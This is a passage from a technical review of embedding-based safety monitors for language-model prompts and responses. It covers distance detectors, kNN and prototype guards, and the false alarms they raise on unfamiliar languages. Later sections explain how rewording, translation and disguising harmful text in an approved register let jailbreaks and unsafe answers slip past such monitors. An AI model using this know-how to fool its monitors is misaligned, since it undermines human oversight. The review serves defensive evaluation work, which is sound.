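Treating unfamiliar text as suspicious can cause false alarms, as it did on the benchmark's 500 harmless conversations in Swahili. At the threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the Gemma 2 9B guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili ones. It flagged 10.9% of them when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance.

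At the same threshold, the detector caught 1.8% of the insecure code, so it was far more sensitive to a change of language than to a security flaw. A healthcare operator who launched a Swahili service with this detector would block nearly every answer.

Feng and colleagues then tried their remedy of adding harmless anomalies to the reference data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations lowered the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. This is a strong result for so little work, and it didn't require retraining the guard model.

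The Mahalanobis formula may explain why so few examples can be enough. Suppose 10,000 safe conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili text lies 100 units from their mean in that direction, so its squared distance is 10,000. Adding twenty Swahili examples to the safe set raises the variance to about 21, which reduces the squared distance of similar text to about 480.

The discount applies to everything in that direction, however harmful. Once Swahili is familiar, a Swahili answer that gives five times the correct painkiller dose gets the same discount as a correct answer, and the operator has to rely on the guard model to catch it. The guard model's perfect record on harmless Swahili doesn't show that it can, because a model that called all Swahili text safe would have the same record. Feng and colleagues report no test on harmful Swahili, and the stable recall on the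 seven failures doesn't fill that gap because those conversations didn't test Swahili.

The repair is also possible only after false alarms have occurred. Someone must notice them, confirm that the conversations are harmless and add examples, then repeat this for the next language, file format or medical subject. Even after the repair, the false-alarm rate on Swahili was more than seven times the intended 1%. The approach seems reasonable when reviewers check the alarms and traffic changes slowly, but it is much harder to justify when an alarm automatically blocks the answer.

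### Measuring distance to unsafe examples as well

The distance calculation itself can also use labels. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that judges the user's prompt before the model answers. At each layer, it averages the activations of safe prompts and of harmful prompts to form two prototypes, then compares the new prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the two. It combines the most informative layers using learned weights.

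Comparing two distances behaves very differently from measuring one. If both classes share a covariance matrix Σ, the difference between the squared distances is

D²(z, safe) − D²(z, unsafe) = 2(μᵤ − μₛ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z + constant

Here z is the new prompt's activation vector, and μₛ and μᵤ are the safe and unsafe prototypes. Suppose the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), with a variance of 1 in both directions. A prompt at (0, 0) has squared distances of 0 from the safe prototype and 4 from the unsafe one. For a harmless Swahili prompt at (0, 100), the squared distances are 10,000 and 10,004. The difference is −4 in both cases, so the unfamiliar language doesn't change the classification. But a harmful prompt of an unforeseen kind at (0, 100) would also get the same classification.

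On eight collections of prompts, the method averaged an F1 score of 88.3% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 90.2% with OLMo2 7B. WildGuard, the best guard model tested, averaged 88.9%, and Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.6%. These averages make every method look better than it is, because two of the collections contain only harmful prompts and a third is 90% harmful. Flagging every prompt would have scored about 71%. On seven collections of harmless prompts, the Llama version wrongly flagged less than 1% of prompts on average, but about 4% on Alpaca.

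The labelled training examples have to resemble the harms that occur in use. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues replaced their training data with Aegis, a different labelled dataset, the Llama version's average F1 fell from 88.3% to 82.0%.

kNNGuard needs far fewer labels. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, keep a bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts and let the nearest ones vote on each new prompt. They report F1 scores as good as or better than those of fine-tuned guard models across six domains, and an operator can change the policy by editing the bank.

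Ronchetti (2026) describes the calculation in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*. The 13 nearest examples vote, each with a weight of one divided by its distance. With only three neighbours, an unsafe one at a distance of 0.1 and safe ones at 0.2 and 0.4 would have weights of 10, 5 and 2.5, giving a risk score of 10/17.5, or 0.57. One vote uses activations from nine layers of a language model, and another uses embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The final score uses the more confident vote, or blends the two when their confidence is similar.

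The method recognises topics much better than harm. Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary from the security company that helped develop the method, reports F1 scores of 95% to 99% for keeping coding and medical assistants on topic. Averaged over all six domains, the false positive and miss rates add up to 26.3%, and most of the difficulty is in safety, jailbreaks and attacks hidden in prompts. In Ronchetti's tests on short prompts from Aegis, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.81 with one language model and 0.75 with another.

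The AUROC of the activation vote also fell on long prompts, to 0.59 and 0.52 for those of more than 1,000 tokens, because long texts produce different activations from the short examples in the bank. Using longer examples in the bank and scoring each stretch of 256 tokens raised the average to 0.83. The small encoder received only the first 256 tokens but had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.76, because harmful subjects in this collection tended to run through the whole prompt.

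Some detectors keep only harmful examples instead of the usual safe ones. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) does this with the probabilities a model gives to its first token. Its stated reason is that harmful requests form a tight cluster in those features, whereas harmless ones vary widely. T3, which learns only from safe text, depends on safe text being more predictable than harmful text.

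### Reading the prompt and the response together

The methods above mostly evaluate prompts, but *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) also evaluates the response. It joins the embeddings of the prompt and the response into one vector. For a label such as "harmful or illegal", a language model writes 200 prompts that match the label and 200 that don't, and the target model answers them. PROOD fits one Gaussian to each group and compares how probable a new prompt-response pair is under each. It keeps only the covariances between matching coordinates of prompt and response, because 400 examples are far too few to estimate the millions of others. A version with the full covariance matrix had an F1 score of zero on all three benchmarks.

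On AdvBench, PROOD had an F1 score of 0.934, compared with 0.871 for an earlier method that used only prompts and 0.731 for cosine distance to the same kinds of labelled example. Some of the paper's other figures can't be right. It gives cosine distance an AUROC of 0.801 and an FPR@95 of 9.7%, but that FPR@95 implies an AUROC of at least 0.858.

The labels in these benchmarks also describe the prompt, not the response. PROOD decides within the first 20 tokens of the response, and a refusal such as "I can't help with that" usually begins there. PROOD may therefore have identified many harmful prompts from the model's refusals, in which case there was no unsafe output to stop. Tint reports no separate results for harmful prompts that the model answered.

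*Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) uses labels for the interaction itself. The method learns one matrix from safe responses and another from unsafe responses, each predicting the next token's embedding from the current one. It does the same for prompts. It classifies a new exchange as unsafe if the unsafe matrices predict it sufficiently better than the safe ones.

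On 12,000 exchanges from BeaverTails, the version that read only responses had a recall of 78.2%, an accuracy of 78.4% and an F1 score of 80.0%, which together imply a false positive rate of about 21%. Adding the prompt left the F1 score unchanged, while reading only the prompt lowered it to 73.1%. For responses of at least 150 tokens, the F1 score of the version that read both prompt and response rose to 86.7%, but its accuracy rose only to 81.4%. Unsafe exchanges were more common among these longer ones, which by itself raises F1.

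On Aegis, the best F1 score was 77.0%. Akrout and colleagues compare this with 86.8% for a fine-tuned guard model, although elsewhere they give that model's score as 80.8%. Their method needs labelled safe and unsafe text, although they describe it as needing no task-specific training.

Other evidence also favours reading the response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that the best classifier it tested owed almost all of its performance to the response. But the classifiers it tested were trained on prompts and responses together, so one trained only on prompts might have done better than the comparison suggests.

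### How much the labels add

None of these studies adds only unsafe labels while keeping the encoder, texts and scoring rule fixed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The available comparisons mostly suggest that the labels help. On XSTest, where harmless questions resemble harmful ones, T3's AUROC was 0.58, while the Llama version of the prototype method had an F1 score of 97.4%, compared with 61% for flagging everything. Some of that difference may come from the prototype method's use of a language model's activations instead of text embeddings, and T3's test used safe prompts from other sources.

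MOOD offers a closer comparison on unforeseen harms. For each of the seven failures, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the original data plus labelled examples of the other six. Average recall on the omitted failure was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance.

For hidden tool use, recall was 40.7% with the extra labels and 8.5% with distance, partly because examples of one kind of deception about tools help with the other. For jailbreaks, recall was slightly higher with distance, at 64.7% compared with 61.2%. Both approaches caught less than 2% of the insecure code. An operator with a limited budget would probably gain more from labelling a wider range of failures than from adding a distance score, but the distance score costs little and caught some jailbreaks that the original guard model missed.

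Labels can't help if the embedding doesn't contain the relevant difference. Ronchetti also tested kNNGuard on answers that a source passage either supported or contradicted, a task similar to checking a painkiller dose against a medical leaflet. The vote based on sentence embeddings had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.56 at every text length, despite having labelled examples of both kinds, and even when the whole text fitted into the encoder. The vote based on a language model's activations had an AUROC of 0.99 on short texts but close to 0.6 on long ones, even with longer reference examples.

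## How the choice of embedding changes the result

If an encoder gives two texts the same vector, no distance, two-sample test or classifier that works from the vectors can tell them apart. A larger reference set won't help, because the encoder has already removed the difference between the texts.

This can be stated exactly. Let p and q be the distributions of approved and new texts, and let c be whatever the encoder turns a text into. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of texts splits into two parts:

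KL(p(text) ‖ q(text)) = KL(p(c) ‖ q(c)) + KL(p(text | c) ‖ q(text | c))

The difference between two batches of texts is the difference between their vectors plus the average difference between the batches among texts that share a vector. No test on the vectors can measure the second part. Neither part can be negative, so encoding can hide a difference but can't create one. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) derives this for texts sorted into clusters, but the same steps work for any encoder that always gives a text the same vector.

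Suppose every approved answer reads "two tablets" and half of the new ones read "ten tablets". The divergence between the texts is log 2, or about 0.69. If the encoder maps both phrases to the same vector, the divergence between the vectors is zero.

Exact ties are rare. More often, a dangerous edit moves the vector less than a harmless change of wording does.

### An early lesson from MAUVE

Researchers who evaluate text generators met this problem before safety researchers did. MAUVE, a metric from 2021, compares a model's writing with human writing. It embeds both sets of texts with a language model, sorts the vectors into clusters (500 in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments) and compares how often texts from each set fall into each cluster. Its scores agreed well with human judgements of quality, which its creators attributed to a new way of measuring the gap between distributions.

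Pimentel and colleagues found that the method worked mainly because it clustered the embeddings. Standard divergences worked about as well when computed on the clusters. But the clusters were a poor substitute for the texts themselves. The probabilities they implied even correlated negatively with those the models assigned to their own texts.

The researchers tested what the clusters captured by splitting 5,000 human-written articles into two halves and altering one half. Shuffling the words or deleting common function words greatly increased the measured difference between the halves. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, and the metric still scored this broken English as closer to human writing than the output of GPT-2 XL, the largest generator in the test. Cutting each article to a third of its length had more effect than deleting those three words.

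*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports poor results with features based on short strings of words, but useful results with several kinds of language-model embeddings.

Ignoring small details, such as a missing "the", may have helped MAUVE rank good text generators, which seldom make such errors. Ignoring them is dangerous in a safety monitor, because a small detail such as a dose may determine whether an output is safe.

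### Small edits that change the meaning

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) measured how a single wrong fact affects a text's embedding. A language model wrote two versions of each source text. One kept the facts but changed the style, and the other kept nearly all the wording but altered one fact, such as replacing a magnesium surface with a beryllium one. In 99.58% of 8,327 test examples, a small encoder placed the version with the wrong fact closer to the original than the accurate rewrite. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the version with the wrong fact and 0.827 for the accurate rewrite.

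The test is harsh because the accurate rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. The average gap between the two cosines was 0.119 in the quarter of examples with the least expansion and 0.217 in the quarter with the most. Length therefore explains part of the failure, but probably not most of it.

Adeola then retrained the encoder to prefer the accurate rewrites. It did so in 29.4% of cases, a large improvement but still below the 50% expected by chance. The retraining also reduced accuracy from 71% to 53% for a classifier that used the embeddings to judge whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral towards another.

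Negation causes similar errors. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight widely used encoders on sets of a sentence, a close paraphrase and a negated copy. On average, the encoders placed the original closer to the paraphrase than to the negated copy in 77% of cases. When the paraphrase was replaced with a sentence that people had rated as only roughly similar, the original was closer to the negated copy about half the time.

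Despite these failures, the vectors can still contain the relevant information. Cao gave more weight to the coordinates that best separated paraphrases from negations in a few training examples. With 200 examples, this raised average accuracy from 59% to 74% on a harder benchmark that mixes negation with antonyms, where guessing gives 33%. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar result for the text encoders in vision-language models. Adding "not" moved a vector by about 31% of its length in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score reflected this shift poorly.

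The reweighting needs examples of the difference it is meant to detect. When Cao learned the weights from simple negation and applied them to the harder benchmark, accuracy rose by only about two points. An operator therefore has to know which harm to expect to know which coordinates to favour.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. The check flagged a rewrite if the cosine similarity between the old and new versions fell below 0.60. It approved every rewrite, including all 56 that broke the meaning as well as the 15 that were faithful. In one instruction, "Withhold the study drug" became "Administer the study drug", and the cosine similarity was 0.96.

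A different threshold would not have fixed the problem. The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of change on two separately written sets of instructions. An AUROC below 0.5 means that faithful rewrites tended to look more suspicious than changed instructions.

| Change to the instruction | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Quantity or unit altered | 0.16 | 0.07 |
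| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Altered quantities were among the worst cases, which is a problem for the painkiller example. The nearest approved text to an answer that gives five times the right dose is probably the same answer with the right dose. A correct answer worded differently may well be farther from any approved text, and a nearest-neighbour score would then rank the dangerous answer as safer.

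Frias traces the inversion to how people write. Reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In these texts, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and faithful restatements only about 6%. When Frias held this word overlap fixed, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across nine encoder set-ups. The two best set-ups scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at separating complete reversals from paraphrases with the same high overlap.

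Some encoders do represent reversals, so the claim that embeddings can't handle negation is too strong. But with one of the best encoders, the deployed check scored only 0.43 on the second set of instructions, where guessing gives 0.5, because real edits don't come with matched wording. The audit is also small, with ten pairs in each group and one annotator.

### Errors that keep the topic and style

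*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether embeddings can detect hallucinations in systems that look up documents before answering. A hallucination here is an answer that the documents don't support. The embedding score was one minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any retrieved document. Sinha averaged it with two other scores, one from a model that judges whether a document implies each sentence and one based on matching individual words. Sinha then used known hallucinations to set a threshold meant to catch 95% of them.

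| Source of the errors | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| Biographies written by GPT-3 (WikiBio) | 96.5% | 50% |
| Answers from six models (RAGTruth) | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| Errors written by ChatGPT (HaluEval) | 94.5% | 100% |

The embedding score alone also flagged every faithful answer on HaluEval, and replacing the encoder with a much larger one from OpenAI made no difference.

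A swapped answer is usually about a different subject, so it lies far from the document. In that test, hallucinated answers had an average score of 0.49 and faithful ones 0.11, so a developer who ran only that test would have expected a perfect detector. ChatGPT's errors kept the subject and tone of a correct answer, and the averages were much closer, at 0.33 for hallucinated answers and 0.30 for faithful ones.

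Automatic methods can detect many of the HaluEval errors. Sinha gave the document and the answer to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked whether the answer was faithful. It caught 67% of the hallucinations and flagged 7% of the faithful answers. With its threshold loosened to catch the same share of hallucinations, the embedding-based detector would have flagged an estimated 78% of the faithful answers. Flagging 67% of all answers at random would be expected to catch as many hallucinations while flagging only 67% of the faithful answers.

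This is a small study by one author, and some of its figures are uncertain. The judge was tested on about 200 examples, so its false positive rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%, and an appendix gives it as 11%. The WikiBio result rests on about 19 faithful texts, because 92% of that collection is hallucinated. Sinha calls the failure a fundamental property of semantic similarity, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. They tested ready-made scores, not a classifier trained on the embeddings with labelled errors, and Cao's results suggest that such training can recover some of what cosine similarity misses.

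The narrower finding is still convincing because it fits what Adeola and Frias measured in other ways. It is also worrying for detectors that rely on a general reference set of approved text. Sinha's detector could at least compare each answer with documents on the same question, while a general reference set may contain nothing about the drug.

### Why cosines from different encoders are not comparable

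Many encoders produce vectors that cluster in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. This property, called anisotropy, makes unrelated texts look similar.

Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a shared part, of length 0.9, plus a part specific to the text. If the specific parts of two texts have a cosine of s, the texts have a cosine of

0.9² + (1 − 0.9²) × s = 0.81 + 0.19s

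Two unrelated texts (s = 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.81, and two related texts (s = 0.5) have one of about 0.91. The related texts still score higher, but all scores from unrelated to identical fall between 0.81 and 1. Subtracting the average embedding removes the part that the embeddings share and restores the original scale, which is one advantage of the Mahalanobis score over plain cosine.

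Cao found this crowding in the E5 family of encoders, whose cosines lay between 0.6 and 1 even for sentence pairs that people had rated as dissimilar. Most other encoders gave such pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8. The railway assistant described earlier rejects questions whose average cosine with the retrieved passages is below 0.3. With an E5 encoder, it would probably never reject a question.

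The scale can also change between versions of one model. The average cosine for the same contradictory sentences rose from 0.30 to 0.80 after Adeola's retraining.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can even be arbitrary. They study simple recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like an item by taking the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector. For example, two films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply the first number in every film's vector by 3 and divide the first number in every user's vector by 3, all the predictions stay the same, but the two films' vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity becomes 0.8.

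One common training method leaves this scaling undetermined, so nothing in the data favours 0 over 0.8. Another method fixes the scaling, but the resulting cosine may not measure meaning well. Steck and colleagues prove this only for linear models and expect similar or worse problems in deep ones. They list training with cosine in the objective as one remedy, and their result applies less directly to encoders trained that way. This kind of rescaling would not change the Mahalanobis score unless the operator first set every vector to length 1, because the covariance matrix changes to match.

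Word frequency also affects the result. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine similarity between embeddings from BERT, an older language model, understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements.

### Layers, pooling and other settings

After picking a model, an operator still has to choose which of its activations to use. In the MOOD experiments, distances helped much more when computed from the guard model's last-token activations than from the original model's activations averaged over all tokens. The two setups differed in both training and pooling, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

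Averaging over tokens can dilute a small error. If a 300-token answer contains one wrong number and only that token's vector changes, the average moves by 1/300 of the change, though in practice the surrounding vectors change a little too. Adeola chose an encoder that uses only the last token's vector, partly to avoid this dilution. Before retraining, the encoder still ranked the wrong fact above the correct one almost every time, so changing the pooling method is not enough by itself.

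Small changes are harder to detect in long texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changed "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a 44-word sentence about grants, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Cutting off long texts also lowers accuracy. Adeola's retrained encoder ranked 30% of the rewrites correctly when they fitted within its 1,024-token limit, and 23% when they didn't.

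Longer vectors and larger encoders don't reliably give better results. The check that Frias audited kept only the first 256 numbers of each vector, an option some encoders offer to save space. Using the full vector, with the recommended instruction in front of each text, changed the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.49 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.55 on the other. In Cao's tests, the most accurate encoder on the harder negation benchmark had seven billion parameters, but one with 1.5 billion did worse than several with a few hundred million.

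The operator also chooses whether to embed the user's question with the answer. If the two vectors are joined end to end, the squared distance between two exchanges is the sum of the squared distances between their questions and between their answers. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, a new question has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to an approved question, and the two answers have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The questions contribute 1.6 to the squared distance and the answers contribute 0.08. About 95% of the total comes from the users' text, so an unusual question can make an exchange look unusual even when the answer is ordinary. Giving the question less weight reduces this problem but also removes context that may show why an answer is wrong.

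### T3 with larger encoders

T3, the detector that learns only from safe text, normally combines three encoders. Ganguly and colleagues write that its performance stayed strong when they tried other sentence encoders, and they call this observation heuristic. Their appendix repeats the tests on offensive and toxic text with larger encoders of four and eight billion parameters. The table gives the reported FPR@95 of the one-class version. As explained earlier, these figures may be miss rates, but lower is better either way.

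| Benchmark | Main results | 4-billion encoder | 8-billion encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 40.5% | 38.5% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 39.6% | 35.1% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 41.3% | 40.0% |

Using either larger encoder raises the error rate on OffensEval about twentyfold and lowers the AUROC from 0.994 to about 0.9. None of the results in the table would look robust to an operator who needs a known error rate.

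Ganguly and colleagues ran the extra tests to check that the small Qwen encoder, one of T3's three, hadn't put the older distance methods at a disadvantage. They describe the larger encoders only in connection with those methods, and don't say whether they replaced one of T3's three encoders, replaced all three, or ran T3 on the large encoder alone. If they used only one encoder, the drop may mostly reflect the loss of the other two. The drop might also come from longer vectors or from settings that suited only the original encoders.

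They conclude that T3's advantage comes from its method and not from the embedding, since it still beat the older methods in every column. That is a fair claim about ranking, but an operator who changes the encoder can't assume the 2% figure still holds.

The older methods show the effect of encoder size more clearly, because each used a single encoder throughout. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the AUROC of a method that fits Gaussian clusters rose from 0.66 with the smallest encoder to 0.71 and 0.74 with the larger ones. A nearest-neighbour method changed little, scoring about 0.75, 0.73 and 0.75. Larger encoders may therefore represent offensive intent somewhat better, but the benefit to a detector depends on its formula.

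Ganguly and colleagues also argue that simple distances work well on modern language-model embeddings because these spread out evenly instead of crowding into cones. Cao's measurements suggest that embeddings from at least one of T3's encoders, E5-Large-v2, do crowd together, since models in its family give cosines above 0.6 even for dissimilar sentences. This may affect T3 less than it would a fixed cosine threshold, because T3 compares distances with those between neighbouring texts.

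### Checks before trusting an encoder

Public benchmarks can narrow the choice of embedding. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes NevIR, which requires an encoder to rank two documents correctly for each of two contrasting queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. But an operator also needs to test embeddings on the assistant's own answers, using the same score as in production.

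1. Write four variants of each approved answer: a safe one and an unsafe one that keep most of the wording, and a safe one and an unsafe one that replace most of it. Compare safe with unsafe variants only at the same level of word overlap. This is the design Frias used. Ten answers are too few, since even the best AUROC in that audit, 0.90, had a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.
2. Then compare the unsafe variants that keep most of the wording with the safe ones that replace it. Real traffic contains this unfair comparison, and an encoder can pass the first test and fail this one.
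3. Have someone else write a second set. Frias tried to repair the deployed check by adding word overlap to the score. The repaired check scored 0.75 on the first set of instructions but only 0.53 on the second, which came from a separate writing session.
4. Train a simple classifier on some of the labelled pairs and test it on the rest. If it succeeds where the distance fails, the vectors contain the difference and labels are worth buying. If it fails too, try another encoder, or have a language model read the answer.
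5. Put the same harmful sentence at the start, middle and end of a long answer. If the score hardly moves, or moves only when the sentence comes first, split answers into shorter pieces before embedding them.
6. Measure false alarms separately for harmless changes of language, length and format. A single overall rate could hide a failure like the one on harmless Swahili conversations.
7. Record the encoder's version, layer, pooling, vector length and any instruction placed before the text. If one of these changes, embed the reference set again, set a new threshold and repeat the tests.

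## Rewording and disguised harmful text

An operator can prepare test variants, but users and models will reword text in ways that nobody anticipated, and some people will do so to get harmful text past the monitor. The effect on a distance score depends on whether the rewording is a paraphrase or a disguise.

A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning. For example, "Ten pills daily is fine" is a paraphrase of "You can safely take ten tablets a day". A disguise changes the framing or register so that harmful text resembles approved text. The same overdose advice is disguised when written in the measured style of a patient leaflet. Harmful text can be disguised without any intent to deceive, since a medical chatbot that gets a dose wrong will usually do so in its normal tone.

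Some monitors keep examples of known harmful text and raise an alarm when a new text is close to one of them. Encoders learn to place paraphrases close together, so a reworded copy should still set off the alarm. Other monitors keep only approved text and raise an alarm when a new text is far from it. Paraphrasing a harmful text should leave it about as far from the approved text as before, but disguising it brings it closer.

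### Matching reworded text to known examples

A list of forbidden phrases misses text that expresses the same idea in other words. Searching by meaning can catch such text. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposed this kind of search for a related problem, recognising text that a language model wrote. The provider stores its model's outputs and searches them for passages similar to the one being checked.

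Translation is an extreme form of rewording, because the new text shares almost no words with the original. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested whether matching against known harmful prompts still works on translated ones. They embedded 13,811 known harmful English prompts and scored each new prompt by its highest cosine similarity to any of them. They then used two translation programs to translate the test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives results for one multilingual encoder, with recall measured at a false positive rate of at most 1%.

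| Test prompts | AUROC, English | AUROC, translated | Recall, English | Recall, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-like attacks | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| Same source as the known prompts | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The method still caught about four in five template-like attacks after translation, whereas a list of English phrases would have caught almost none. On Aegis, recall was below 10% even before translation, because the collection covers many kinds of harm and most of its harmful prompts were not close enough to any known example.

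Adding examples didn't solve this. On prompts from the same source as the known ones, using all the examples instead of a quarter of them raised recall in English from 95% to 98%, but also raised the false positive rate from 63% to 80%. The score uses only the closest example, so with more examples, safe prompts are also more likely to be close to a harmful one. Alanova and colleagues report that the filter prevented 96% of successful jailbreaks on this collection. That is hard to reconcile with a recall of about a quarter, so they probably used a much looser threshold for this result than the one in the table.

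In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), researchers reworded 1,440 jailbreak prompts to make them less similar to the matcher's stored examples. Of these, 232 (16.1%) got past the matcher, 48 also got past the system's next check, and 20 (1.4%) succeeded against the target model, compared with 4.9% of the prompts in their original wording. The researchers suggest that rewording a prompt to escape the matcher may remove some of what made it work. But the rewording targeted only the matcher, so 1.4% is not an upper limit on how often reworded prompts could succeed.

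### Harmful text that resembles approved text

Disguised prompts can evade even a classifier that uses labelled examples of harm. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes one that uses a prompt's embedding to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. At its default threshold of 0.25, it caught none of 60 prompts from one family of disguised attacks, to which it gave an average probability of 0.05. With the threshold lowered to 0.03, it caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts.

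The disguised prompts therefore scored below the threshold but still above the harmless ones. Setting the threshold from harmless text alone, as is usual for distance detectors, would have avoided this failure. No harmless prompt was flagged at 0.03, so a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms would have been no higher than that. This method works only while disguised text scores higher than nearly all safe text, and real traffic may include harmless prompts that score higher than the 2,000 tested.

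Ganguly and colleagues ran the most direct test of distance from safe text. They tested T3, their detector that learns only from safe text, on 46 harmful requests disguised as study questions. Both versions of T3 had an AUROC of 0.98, and the reported FPR@95 was 4.35%. The researchers conclude that T3 can detect attacks designed to resemble safe queries because the requests still express harmful intent in atypical ways.

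The test is very small. The 4.35% appears to be a miss rate, as in the other experiments, because 2 out of 46 rounds to 4.35% and no whole number out of the 250 safe test prompts gives that percentage. If T3 did miss 2 of the 46, its true miss rate on such requests could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 15%.

For this test, Ganguly and colleagues also fitted T3 to 1,250 prompts from Dolly instead of the usual mixture, and they took the 250 safe test prompts from Dolly as well. T3 may have flagged the disguised requests because of their study-question format, or simply because they weren't from Dolly. Testing harmless questions from real students would have helped to settle this, but the paper doesn't describe such a test. With the usual reference set, the one-class version had an AUROC of only 0.81 on HarmBench requests. Disguising a request shouldn't make it easier to detect, so the format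 and the narrower reference set probably explain part of the high score.

A detector that performs well against a fixed set of attacks, however large, may still fail against people who know how it works and can adapt to it.

### How overlap limits every detector

If disguised harmful text is similar enough to safe text, no detector can separate them well. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much two distributions differ, as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

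In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) prove a limit for detectors of AI-written text that holds for any two distributions:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Recall and the false positive rate are the probabilities of an alarm under the unsafe and safe distributions, respectively, so recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. Plotting this limit for every false positive rate, capped at 100%, gives the best possible curve, and the area under it is the formula above.

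If TV is 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 21%, and a detector that catches 95% of unsafe outputs must flag at least 75% of safe ones. For 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate, TV has to be at least 0.89.

The limit applies differently to harm than to authorship. A person and a language model can write the same sentence, so their distributions overlap. If a policy judges outputs by their text alone, no text is both safe and unsafe, so TV is 1 and the formula allows a perfect detector. Safe and unsafe outputs begin to overlap when the monitor replaces the text with a simpler representation.

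Embedding a text can't increase TV, just as it can't increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Any event about the vector, such as "the vector lies in this region", is also an event about the text, namely "the encoder places this text in that region". The largest difference in probability therefore can't grow. The same argument applies when the monitor reduces the vector to a distance, but that step can lose far more information because it turns hundreds of numbers into one.

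In the invented example below, a monitor sorts answers by their distance from approved text.

| Distance from approved text | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Disguised unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| Medium | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| High | 5% | 60% | 15% |

Safe and unsafe answers differ most in how often their distance is medium or high. This happens for 30% of safe answers, 90% of undisguised unsafe ones and 50% of disguised ones, so TV is 0.6 without the disguise and 0.2 with it. The disguise lowers the highest possible AUROC from 0.92 to 0.68 and the distance's actual AUROC from 0.87 to 0.61. Collecting more approved text or choosing a better threshold can't raise the AUROC above 0.68 as long as the monitor uses only the three distance categories. A monitor that uses the whole vector or the text itself might do better.

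The formula also gives a minimum TV for a given AUROC. T3's AUROC of 0.98 on the disguised requests implies a TV of at least 0.8 between its scores for those requests and for the safe prompts, so the two sets of scores overlapped little in that test despite the disguise. A low AUROC doesn't imply a low TV, because the detector may be poor. Sadasivan and colleagues call it extremely challenging to estimate the TV between real collections of text from a finite sample, so the formula is more useful for understanding why a detector fails than for predicting its error rate.

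### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this limit is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from the same source. Their example is a social media account that might be run by a bot. One post may not be enough to tell, but an account usually has many. As the number of independent samples grows, the TV between the two possible collections approaches 1, however similar the individual texts are. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to

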